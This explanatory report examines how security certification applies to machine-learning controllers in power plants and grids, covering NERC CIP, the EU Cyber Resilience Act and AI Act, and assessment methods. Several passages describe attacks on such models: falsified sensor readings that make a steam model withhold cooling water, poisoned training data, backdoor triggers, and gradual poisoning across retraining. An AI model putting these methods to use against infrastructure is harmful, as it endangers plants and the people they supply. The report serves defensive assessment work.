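Companies that own and run the bulk grid in North America must also follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. These standards do not apply to equipment makers. An auditor might ask who had access to a control room in a given month, or how soon the company installed a patch. NERC does not certify controllers, and buying a certified one does not by itself make a company compliant.

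The requirements depend on how much damage the loss of a system could do. Most systems are in the low-impact tier, which has the fewest requirements. A power plant usually has to reach 1,500 MW at one site to enter the medium-impact tier, so a single 600 MW coal unit would normally be low-impact.

Attackers could still cause a large loss by striking many low-impact sites at once, much as they could with a fleet of batteries. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approves a new standard to address this risk. Companies will have to authenticate remote users of systems at these sites, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. Two commenters objected that detection is of little use without a duty to respond. FERC approved the standard anyway, noting that the standard already requires incident response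 plans and that NERC is working on further guidance.

In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC approved 11 more revised standards. They include an exception that lets a company choose an equally effective protection when its equipment cannot perform a required action. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings. FERC worried that nobody would know how often companies used this exception, so it ordered NERC to write criteria and require reports.

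Most of these revisions take effect at the start of the first quarter after the order has been in force for two years. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) lists 1 July 2028 as their date in Ontario, except for CIP-003-11, which takes effect there on 1 July 2029. Companies may adopt the 11 revised standards earlier, so a claim of "CIP compliance" means little without the version numbers.

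### Common Criteria and the Cyber Resilience Act

Common Criteria is an older system for certifying individual products. ISO and the IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408 and last revised it in 2022. The maker writes a security target, a document that lists what the product protects, against which threats and by what means. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a certification body reviews the results.

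The seven assurance levels of the Common Criteria describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined a product, from basic functional tests to mathematical verification of the design. A chip can therefore have a high level for one narrow claim, such as keeping a signing key secret, even if nobody has evaluated the controller that contains it. The European scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and replaces separate national schemes. It groups certificates into two levels, "substantial" and "high".

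EUCC certification is generally voluntary, but the Cyber Resilience Act will make basic security compulsory for most digital products sold in the EU. The whole Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The Commission planned a measure for the last quarter of 2026 that would specify when an EUCC certificate counts as evidence of compliance.

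One duty, in force since 11 September 2026, requires makers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. According to Hunton's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Reporting Obligations Take Effect for Manufacturers*, they must give a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

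Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* explains that the Act lets makers assess ordinary products themselves but sets stricter procedures for those it classes as important or critical. The Act's lists of these products include firewalls and smart-meter gateways but not programmable logic controllers, so the maker of a plant controller can normally certify its own compliance. A buyer who wants independent evidence will have to ask for an IEC 62443 certificate.

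The standards that manufacturers need are also arriving late. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces a standard on general principles, published on 18 November 2026, with more than 30 others in preparation. The Commission expects further standards by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full.

### Nuclear plants

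NERC's CIP standards exempt nuclear systems that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 73.54, a reactor's operator must protect the computers that serve safety, security and emergency functions, along with support systems whose failure could harm those functions. The commission approves the plant's cybersecurity plan and inspects the plant to check that it follows the plan. The commission's main guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.71, was published in 2010 and revised in 2023.

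The international standard, IEC 62645, now in its second edition (2019), sorts a plant's systems into three degrees according to the worst consequences of a successful attack, whereas IEC 62443 starts from the attacker's abilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical guidance, revised in 2021, also recommends protecting systems in proportion to the consequences of an attack.

This approach focuses on the systems that prevent a release of radiation. A learned controller that adjusts feedwater would probably rank below the reactor's trip system. That ranking makes sense for safety, but an attacker who wants only to shut the plant down might be able to do so through the lower-ranked system.

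### One controller through an assessment

*Speed vs. Security*, an article by Gibson for the equipment maker GE Vernova, describes an updated controller for turbines and other power equipment. A dedicated chip checks the hardware and firmware for tampering, and the operating system and applications need valid digital signatures from their publishers. If any check fails, the controller does not start. The controller can also run machine-learning programs.

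Suppose a coal plant buys a controller with similar features and uses it to run a model that manages steam temperature. To sign a file, the maker first computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, then uses a private key to produce a signature for that hash. The controller holds the matching public key and loads the file only if

verify(public key, hash(file), signature) = true

Changing one digit of the file changes the hash, and an attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for the new hash. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the maker's key approved this exact file. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the controller needs a separate rule to reject outdated versions.

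The assessor could then test the controller's features one by one.

| Feature | Example of a test | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Change one byte of an update and try to install it | The controller rejects altered files | Whether the signed file behaves well |
| Access control | Log in as an operator and try to load a new model | Operators cannot replace the model | What an engineer, or a thief with the engineer's login, might load |
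| Message authentication | Send a temperature from an unregistered device | Readings come from registered devices | Whether the readings are correct |
| Input validation | Send a temperature of 5,000 °C | Impossible values do not reach the model | False values that look normal |
| Logging | Change a setpoint, then read the log | Investigators can see who changed what, and when | Why the model chose an action |
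| Patching | Install a test patch and inspect the maker's records of past flaws | The maker can supply fixes and the controller can accept them | Whether the plant installs them in time |
| Vulnerability scan | Compare the software with a database of known flaws | The scan found no known flaw beyond the permitted risk | Flaws that nobody has reported |

The assessor should also ask whether the signature covers the model. A manufacturer might sign the program that runs a neural network but store the network's weights in a separate, unsigned file. The controller could then pass every firmware test and still run a model that an intruder had substituted.

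### What these protections block

These measures make it harder to get the access that most of the attacks on learned controllers described earlier begin with. If each substation authenticates its messages, an attacker on the link to the control centre can block or delay the data but not change it undetected. The same protection stops an attacker from changing a setpoint from 535 °C to 555 °C on its way to the valve. Access control and encryption also make it harder to steal the model or the plant's records.

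The first cyberattack to black out part of a power grid shows why ordinary protections matter. Gibson recounts that in December 2015, attackers used stolen usernames and passwords to enter the networks of three Ukrainian distribution centres. They rewrote firmware, wiped operators' computers and shut down nearly 60 substations, cutting power to more than 230,000 people. A second login factor might have kept the attackers out, and equipment that accepted only signed firmware would have resisted the rewriting.

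The size of the benefit is unclear. The claims that ISASecure certification reduces risk come from the scheme and its customers, and ISASecure offers no comparison of incidents at certified and uncertified plants. Even so, plant operators should secure passwords and remote access before working on defenses against subtle attacks on a neural network.

### Four assumptions that a learned model strains

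Conventional certification depends on specifying the correct behaviour in advance. For example, the controller should reject an altered file, and a tester can check that it does. For the steam model, engineers can specify a maximum temperature, but they cannot write down the right setting for every combination of coal, load and equipment wear, which is one reason to train a model. An assessor who follows the IEC's method could ask whether the maker's threat model includes false measurements. But IEC 62443-4-2 does not limit how much a small error in the readings may change the controller's output. That is left to AI-specific standards and the EU's AI Act.

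Certification also treats a vulnerability as a defect that the maker can find, name and patch. A scanner can look up a program's version in a database of known flaws, but no database lists the readings that mislead one plant's model. Retraining can remove the weaknesses that testers found but may leave others. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as any exploitable "weakness, susceptibility or flaw", which could include a weakness in a trained model. If so, the maker would have to report within 24 hours an attack that exploited it, perhaps long before anyone had a fix.

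*AI and Machine Learning in Automation*, a guest post on the blog of ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes IEC 62443, recommends that plants be able to return to an earlier version of a model. This is useful after a bad update, but the earlier version may share any weakness in the current one.

The third assumption is that a model stays safe as long as its file is unchanged. If the hash of the steam model matches the one the assessor recorded, nobody has altered the model. But the plant may have switched to wetter coal, or its sensors may have drifted, making a model that was safe in January unsafe in June. Conversely, a controller that retrains every day produces 365 new files a year, all different from the one the assessor tested. Signing each file would show where it came from, but not whether it is safe.

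Legal tests for a significant change may not cover retraining. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a product on the market before 11 December 2027 comes under the Act only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Retraining the steam model changes its decisions but arguably does neither, so an older controller might receive a new model every day and stay outside the Act.

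The last assumption is that a controller can trust readings from authenticated devices. Authentication identifies the device that sent a reading but doesn't verify that the reading is true. Many industrial sensors send an analog electrical current to a module that converts it into a number, so the reading can't be signed before it reaches that module. If the sensor is faulty, or an attacker has changed the module's calibration, the module will sign a false number, and the controller can't detect the error from the signature.

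### Valid signatures, wrong command

Suppose the steam model has learned to forecast the temperature five minutes ahead:

forecast = *T* + 4(*F* − 100) − 3(*W* − 100)

*T* is the present steam temperature in °C, and *F* and *W* are the flows of fuel and feedwater as percentages of normal. The controller adds cooling water if the forecast is above 550 °C. The true values are *T* = 544, *F* = 101 and *W* = 99, which give

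544 + 4 + 3 = 551 °C

so the controller should add water. An attacker who controls the conversion module lowers the temperature reading by 0.5 °C and the fuel reading by 0.2 points, and raises the feedwater reading by 0.2. The forecast becomes

543.5 + 3.2 + 2.4 = 549.1 °C

and the controller adds no water. The model is the one the maker signed, and every reading comes from a registered device with a valid signature. All three values are well within the normal range, so input validation accepts them. The scan finds no known flaw, and the log accurately records the false readings and the decision they produced.

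One late dose of cooling water would probably do no harm. A conventional formula with the same coefficients would make the same mistake, but an engineer could predict the mistake by calculation. If the controller is a large neural network, the assessor would have to search for such errors or try to prove that none exist, and a conventional security assessment includes neither task.

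## Certifying a learned controller against attack

A conventional assessment would pass the steam controller in the last example, even though three slightly false readings made it withhold cooling water. To find that weakness, an assessor has to study how the model behaves and where it came from, as well as the security of the software around it.

*SoK* (2026), a review of how advanced AI changes the security of critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant uses corrupted or outdated information, leading to altered protection settings or wrong dispatch assumptions. It concludes that such an assistant needs checks on the origin of its information, limits on its authority, thresholds for escalation and a fallback procedure. Most of these safeguards also apply to a boiler controller, although it is a different kind of system.

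| | Conventional security certification | What a learned controller needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Signed software and a list of its components | A record of the training data, any pre-trained model, and who could alter them |
| What counts as a defect | An unmet requirement or a known flaw | Any reading within the stated limits that leads to a harmful command |
| How testers look for defects | Function tests, vulnerability scans, sometimes penetration tests | Searches for the worst false readings, and trials with poisoned data |
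| Conditions covered | The intended environment and type of attacker | Ranges of fuel, load, grid layout and sensor error, and what happens outside them |
| What the assessor tests | The component or system and its security functions | The model working together with its filter, fallback controller and trip |
| What can void the result | A significant change to the product | Retraining, a new data source, wider authority or a change in the plant |

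### Where the model came from

The maker can record a hash of the training data, the training program and any pre-trained model it started from. An assessor can then repeat the training and check the new model against the one supplied. The two models will rarely be identical, because training usually involves random choices, so the assessor has to compare their outputs on a fixed set of readings.

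A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the records since the maker computed it, but the historian may have stored false values before that. To check for this, the assessor needs evidence from outside the control network. For example, a year of recorded coal flow should add up to roughly the tonnage on the fuel bills. The assessor can also plant false records in a copy of the data and see whether the maker's checks find them.

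Certification is harder when parts of a controller come from outside suppliers. T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* warns that pre-trained models from public repositories may carry backdoors. CISA advises buyers to require a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) and to ask where the supplier's models came from and where they run. It also wants suppliers to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

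Shared data can also undermine a backup. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer et al., 2021) examines camera systems that might read gauges or watch for fires in nuclear plants. Developers often train such systems on public image collections, and nobody may know how much these collections overlap. Products from different companies could therefore share a blind spot, and a test set that overlaps with the training data makes a system look better than it is. Similarly, if a boiler's control policy and learned safety filter are both trained on data from the same historian, an attacker who poisons that data could corrupt both.

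### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an assessor draws 3,000 operating conditions at random from a plant's records, and the controller handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

With *p* at 0.1%, this comes to 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A controller that fails once in 1,000 conditions would therefore pass only about 5% of the time, and a worse one would pass even less often. The assessor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A handy approximation for *n* tests without a failure is

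upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so at an error rate of 0.1%, about 105 of them could be wrong. Showing with the same confidence that it makes fewer than one bad decision a year would take about 315,000 tests without an error.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. At one record every 30 seconds, 3,000 consecutive records cover only 25 hours, and most of them closely resemble their neighbours. The assessor might learn little more from them than from a few dozen well-separated records.

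The larger problem is that the 0.1% limit applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker can choose the conditions. The trigger for the backdoor described earlier occurs in one record in a million, so 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3% chance of including it. A controller with that backdoor and no other fault fails in 0.0001% of ordinary conditions, so the assessor's limit is correct, but an attacker who can set the three trigger readings can make the controller fail every time.

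More random tests would not show that a learned controller can withstand attack, because a failure rate measures how often bad conditions arise and an attacker needs only one that they can create.

### Letting the tester play the attacker

The assessor can instead search for harmful readings, using projected gradient descent or a trained attacker. If the assessor runs one search from each of 3,000 randomly chosen operating conditions and none succeeds, the same arithmetic supports a more useful conclusion, with 95% confidence, that this search would succeed in fewer than 0.1% of operating conditions.

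Another search might find attacks that the first one missed. Chung and Zhang's voltage controller, for example, had no violations under the attack used in its training and 257 under a different one. An attacker with lasting access to the network can also wait for a vulnerable interval before striking. If 0.1% of a year's five-minute intervals are vulnerable, one occurs about every three and a half days.

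The result therefore means little unless the assessor reports how thorough the search was. A buyer needs to know which readings the tester could falsify and by how much, how well the tester knew the model, how long the search ran, and what counted as harm. Another laboratory can try to refute a specific claim such as "No line went more than 5% over its rating when a tester with a full copy of the model could alter all 68 measurements by up to 1%", but not one as vague as "Robust to adversarial attack".

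T&D World's article calls robustness testing a prerequisite for deployment. This is a trade magazine's opinion, but it is hard to dispute for a controller that can move valves or breakers, because the tests can run in a simulator without putting the plant at risk. CISA also recommends regular exercises in which testers attack the AI system.

### What a robustness bound adds

A mathematical bound covers every attack of a given size, including ones that nobody has tried. One common form is

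change in the command ≤ *L* × largest error in any reading

where *L* is a number that the assessor proves for the whole range of permitted readings. Suppose *L* is 3 °C of setpoint for each 1% of error. If an attacker can falsify readings by at most 1%, no combination of false readings can move the steam setpoint by more than 3 °C.

The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker exceeds 1%, so someone has to show that the plant's other checks would catch a larger error. The proof must also describe the model as it runs on the plant's controller, which may round numbers differently from the assessor's computer.

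A bound on the error in one decision may not limit the total error over a series of decisions. If the model outputs changes to the setpoint, and each change can be wrong by up to 3 °C, ten errors in the same direction could leave the setpoint 30 °C off.

A robust controller can still be wrong. A controller that always orders 540 °C has an *L* of zero because it ignores its readings. A poisoned model could hold a dangerous value just as steadily. The assessor therefore needs a second proof that the command itself stays within limits, for instance that the setpoint never exceeds 545 °C.

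### The model together with its safeguards

Because proofs about a large model are infeasible, much of the certificate has to rest on the filter, the fallback controller and the trip. Testing each of them alone can miss failures that arise when they work together. Malik's grid filter correctly rejected unsafe actions, but it apparently took no action in their place, so an overloaded line stayed overloaded.

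In the earlier boiler example, the fallback controller takes over at 554 °C to keep the steam below 565 °C. With one minute between checks, two minutes for the fallback to stop the rise and warming of up to 3 °C a minute, an assessor can work out the worst case for different errors in the thermometer:

| Thermometer reads low by | True temperature when it shows just under 554 °C | At the next check | After the fallback stops the rise |
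|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 554 °C | 557 °C | 563 °C |
| 2 °C | 556 °C | 559 °C | 565 °C |
| 5 °C | 559 °C | 562 °C | 568 °C |

The design works for thermometer errors of up to 2 °C. The certificate should state that limit and identify the thermometer as a part the plant must protect, since an attacker who can falsify its reading by 5 °C defeats the handover without tampering with the model.

The certificate should also state other operating limits. If the assessor tested the model on coal with 8% to 12% moisture, a delivery at 18% takes the plant outside those limits, and the controller should hand over control or return to advisory mode.

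The search for harmful readings should test the model, filter and handover together. It should look for readings that push the steam above 565 °C, whether or not the model's command looks odd. It should also count attacks that make the filter reject everything or force repeated handovers, because an attacker may only want to stop the plant from running normally.

CISA recommends testing AI in stages, first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. Attack tests belong in the first two stages. On the working boiler, the assessor can check that the fallback takes over smoothly, because simulators may not reproduce that switch accurately.

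### When retraining voids the certificate

A security certificate normally allows some updates without a full reassessment, because makers would patch less often if they had to repeat the whole assessment each time. Retraining is harder to judge than a patch because it can change the model's response to every reading, even if the program around it stays the same.

The strictest rule is to freeze the model and certify each new version from scratch. This suits a controller that is retrained every few months, as DeepThermal's design allows, but not one that is retrained every day. A more practical rule would void the certificate whenever the maker changes the model's inputs, authority, operating limits or data sources. After routine retraining that changes none of these, the plant would rerun an agreed set of tests before using the new model.

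Repeated testing can let flawed models pass by chance. A model that fails in 0.1% of conditions has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. If a plant produced 365 such models in a year, about 18 would pass. Each round of testing also needs new conditions, or the developers may end up with models that do well only on familiar ones.

An attacker could exploit a rule that compares each model only with the previous one. Suppose the rule lets retraining move the steam setpoint for any operating condition by up to 0.2 °C a day. Poisoned training records that raised the setpoint by the full 0.2 °C each day would raise it by 18 °C in 90 days, and every update would pass. The plant should therefore compare each new model with the one the assessor certified.

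In North America, NERC's cybersecurity standards say nothing for or against AI, according to a blog post on Energy Central. A model on a covered system therefore falls under the ordinary change-management rules, which *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) considers directly relevant to AI security functions that influence the grid. The same report warns that a model with altered data or parameters can keep producing plausible output after it has become unreliable. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) says companies that update their models often may struggle to meet the change-management rules.

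### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

Of the large jurisdictions described here, only the European Union has a law that explicitly mentions attacks on trained models. The AI Act's duties concerning these attacks apply only to "high-risk" systems, which in electricity supply means safety components. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property.

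A neural network that decides when to trip a turbine would clearly qualify as high-risk. A combustion optimizer in advisory mode probably would not, because the operator, the PID loops and the trip could each stop its mistakes from injuring anyone. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that the high-risk category does not cover every AI system used in critical infrastructure.

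It is unclear whether a controller that runs a whole boiler or switches power lines counts as a safety component under the EU AI Act. Its failure could damage property or contribute to a blackout, which suggests that it does. But recital 55, which is not binding but helps courts interpret the Act, describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls. A maker could argue that a main controller does not fit this description, since the boiler cannot run without it.

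That argument would oddly impose strict rules on a learned alarm but none on the learned controller it monitors. Regulators might well reject it, given the wording about failures that endanger people or property. Until they or a court decide, a maker can use it to try to avoid the duties.

### Article 15 and self-assessment

For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, makers have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

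- tampering with training data
- tampering with pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model

This covers most of the attacks on learned controllers described earlier. The article also recognises backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a maker can count a fallback controller towards compliance. It sets no test or numerical limit. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a network-equipment maker, also lists Article 9 on risk management and Article 17 on quality management as relevant to AI security.

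Under Article 42, a system certified under an EU Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the certificate covers them, once the Official Journal has listed the scheme. If a controller's Common Criteria security target covers signed updates but not false readings, the presumption does not extend to false readings. An IEC 62443 certificate from ISASecure does not create the presumption, because ISASecure is not an EU scheme.

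The Cyber Resilience Act offers a second route. A high-risk AI product that meets that law's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the maker's declaration shows the required level of protection. The maker still has to show that this protection covers poisoning and adversarial inputs.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems for electricity supply examine their own quality system and technical documents, and no independent body has to check them. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and an AI component built into a product covered by EU safety law follows that product's procedure. Authorities can inspect a self-assessed controller later, but probably few will have staff who can run a serious attack test.

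Much like the practical rule on retraining above, the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the maker planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The maker therefore sets how far the controller can change without a new assessment. A plant operator who exceeds those limits may take on the maker's legal duties, because the Act treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider.

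### The dates after the 2026 amendment

For electricity systems, makers don't have to meet these duties until 2 December 2027, when the human-oversight duty also starts. Lewis Silkin reports that an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date from 2 August 2026.

Older controllers may remain exempt for longer, because Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment also clarified the scope of this exemption. In the Commission's original proposal, one unit lawfully on the market was enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, so a maker that sold one boiler controller in November 2027 could go on selling that model for years. It is unclear whether daily retraining counts as a significant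 design change, though a maker would presumably argue that it does not.

### Standards still under construction

Technical standards are needed to turn the word "appropriate" in Article 15 into tests. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed the duties partly so that companies would have standards to work from. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been developing prEN 18282, a standard for the cybersecurity of AI systems. It was still a draft when the Commission proposed the delay in late 2025. Makers who follow a finished standard get a legal presumption of conformity only after it has been listed in the Official Journal.

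ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, moved faster. Its TS 104 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI under 13 principles, from design to disposal, and ETSI has since developed it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Developers have to test models before release and treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests, which is useful when a controller is retrained. But the requirements are general and do not specify, for example, how far a tester should falsify a boiler's temperature reading. Meeting them also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

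CISA lists the ETSI document among the leading AI standards, but cautions that current international standards mostly suit office IT. It also warns that AI may not meet the safety standards that operational technology requires.

In 2024, ISO and the IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes: what existing safety standards can handle, what needs extra methods, and what no known method makes acceptable. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly or is fully separated from it. Nobody can certify a product against a technical report because it contains no requirements. The two bodies have been working on a more detailed successor, TS 22440.

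In 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles under which the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. US rules already sort equipment in a similar way. As Al Rashdan and colleagues explain, safety-related systems have to meet strict quality requirements, while other systems mainly have to avoid interfering with the safety-related ones. Equipment that isn't safety-related but matters to the plant's overall risk may get some extra scrutiny. A learned feedwater controller would probably fall into one of the two less strict categories.

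### The framework with 111 controls

The most detailed proposal for the electricity sector this year is the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector, which one consultant, Suhail Ahmad Rana, posted in April 2026 on SSRN, a site for papers that have not necessarily had peer review. It has 111 controls (required measures or procedures) in 11 risk domains. Rana writes in *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure* that the framework supplements NERC's cybersecurity standards. He has mapped its controls to those standards and to four other frameworks, including IEC 62443 and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. A second paper, from May, uses the controls to look for gaps in NERC's standards.

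Rana argues for the framework on the grounds that no mandatory standard governs a model's integrity, adversarial threats, drift or AI's influence on operators. In North America, it is true that no mandatory standard addresses these matters specifically, but the claim is slightly overstated because general rules on access and changes still apply to a model on a covered system. In Europe, Article 15 will govern several of these matters.

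The mapping could save a utility work, because an auditor who knows NERC's standards could see where the AI measures fit. But an auditor can use the controls only to check whether a company manages its models carefully, not whether a particular model withstands an attack. The number of controls is also a poor guide to security, because a company could meet 110 of them and miss the one that keeps intruders off its training server. Rana offers pilot assessments and advisory work but lists no results from a utility.

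EPRI's project may produce something closer to test evidence. EPRI (2026) promises "evidence packages" with templates for what the supplier and the user of an AI system must each document. EPRI has scheduled version 1.0 and templates for safety and reliability cases for months 13 to 18 of the project, and aims to release the full toolkit in 2028, after the AI Act's duties for electricity start.

Other bodies offer guidance. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has consulted on good-practice guidance for AI assurance, and its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) links wider use of AI on the networks to a need for clear accountability and proportionate assurance. *AI Regulation In The Energy Sector Is Not Slowing Down* (Bhavsar, 2026) points to a NIST profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO* takes a company through questions about its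 readiness for AI, which may help the company plan but gives a buyer no independent evidence.

No learned controller in a power plant or on a grid is publicly known to hold a certificate for resistance to attacks on its model. Such a certificate may exist, because makers don't always publish their assessments. But the assessor would have had to devise most of the tests, since no finished standard sets them for this kind of controller. A supplier may hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, so the certificate isn't evidence about a particular model.

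### What should an assessor certify?

The missing standards partly reflect a disagreement over whether to certify the model at all.

Those who want to certify the model argue that the safeguards cannot make up for a bad one. A trip doesn't stop a poisoned policy from wasting fuel, and a fallback controller that takes over every week removes most of the learned controller's benefit. *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* adds that learned models behave unpredictably in unseen conditions or under attack, in ways that conventional frameworks for cybersecurity and control safety don't cover. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same readings and doesn't adapt unless someone retrains it, so the paper overstates the difficulty when it calls AI models inherently random and adaptive. Certification is difficult mainly because nobody can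 test every reading or prove much about a large network.

That obstacle is the main argument for certifying only the safeguards. A filter or trip can be simple enough for an engineer to analyse completely, it works whatever has gone wrong with the model, and its certificate stays valid when the model is retrained. The Simplex architecture uses this approach. The weakness of the approach is that the safeguards have to cover every serious harm and use sensors that the attacker can't falsify. On a boiler, a separate high-temperature trip comes close to meeting these requirements for one kind of harm. On a stressed grid there may be no safe fallback, because doing nothing can also lead to a blackout.

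The most cautious position is to keep learned models out of safety functions altogether. One reason, given in T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*, is that AI brings threats that traditional SCADA systems did not face, such as poisoned data that leads to dangerous recommendations. The rule is sound for protection systems today, because relays and trips already work well without learning, and a learned trip would share weaknesses with the controller it is supposed to stop. However, the EU's AI Act does not forbid learned safety components, and a model that spots a failing pump early could prevent accidents that a simple threshold would not. It could serve as an extra alarm, with the conventional trip left in place.

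When models are kept out of protection, what to certify in the controllers themselves depends on how much damage a controller can do before something independent stops it. Suppose hardware outside the model prevents a controller from changing a site's output by more than 100 MW in ten minutes, and the grid always has reserves for a sudden loss of 1,800 MW. Even with the model under an attacker's full control, that site cannot exhaust the reserves in those ten minutes. Certifying the limiting hardware therefore covers that risk, and evidence about the model is mainly useful for estimating the owner's fuel costs.

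An attack on a model shared by 20 sites could move 2,000 MW at once, even if the hardware at every site works as certified. Certifying each site separately would miss this risk, so the assessor would also need to test the shared model against attack or limit how many sites may run it.
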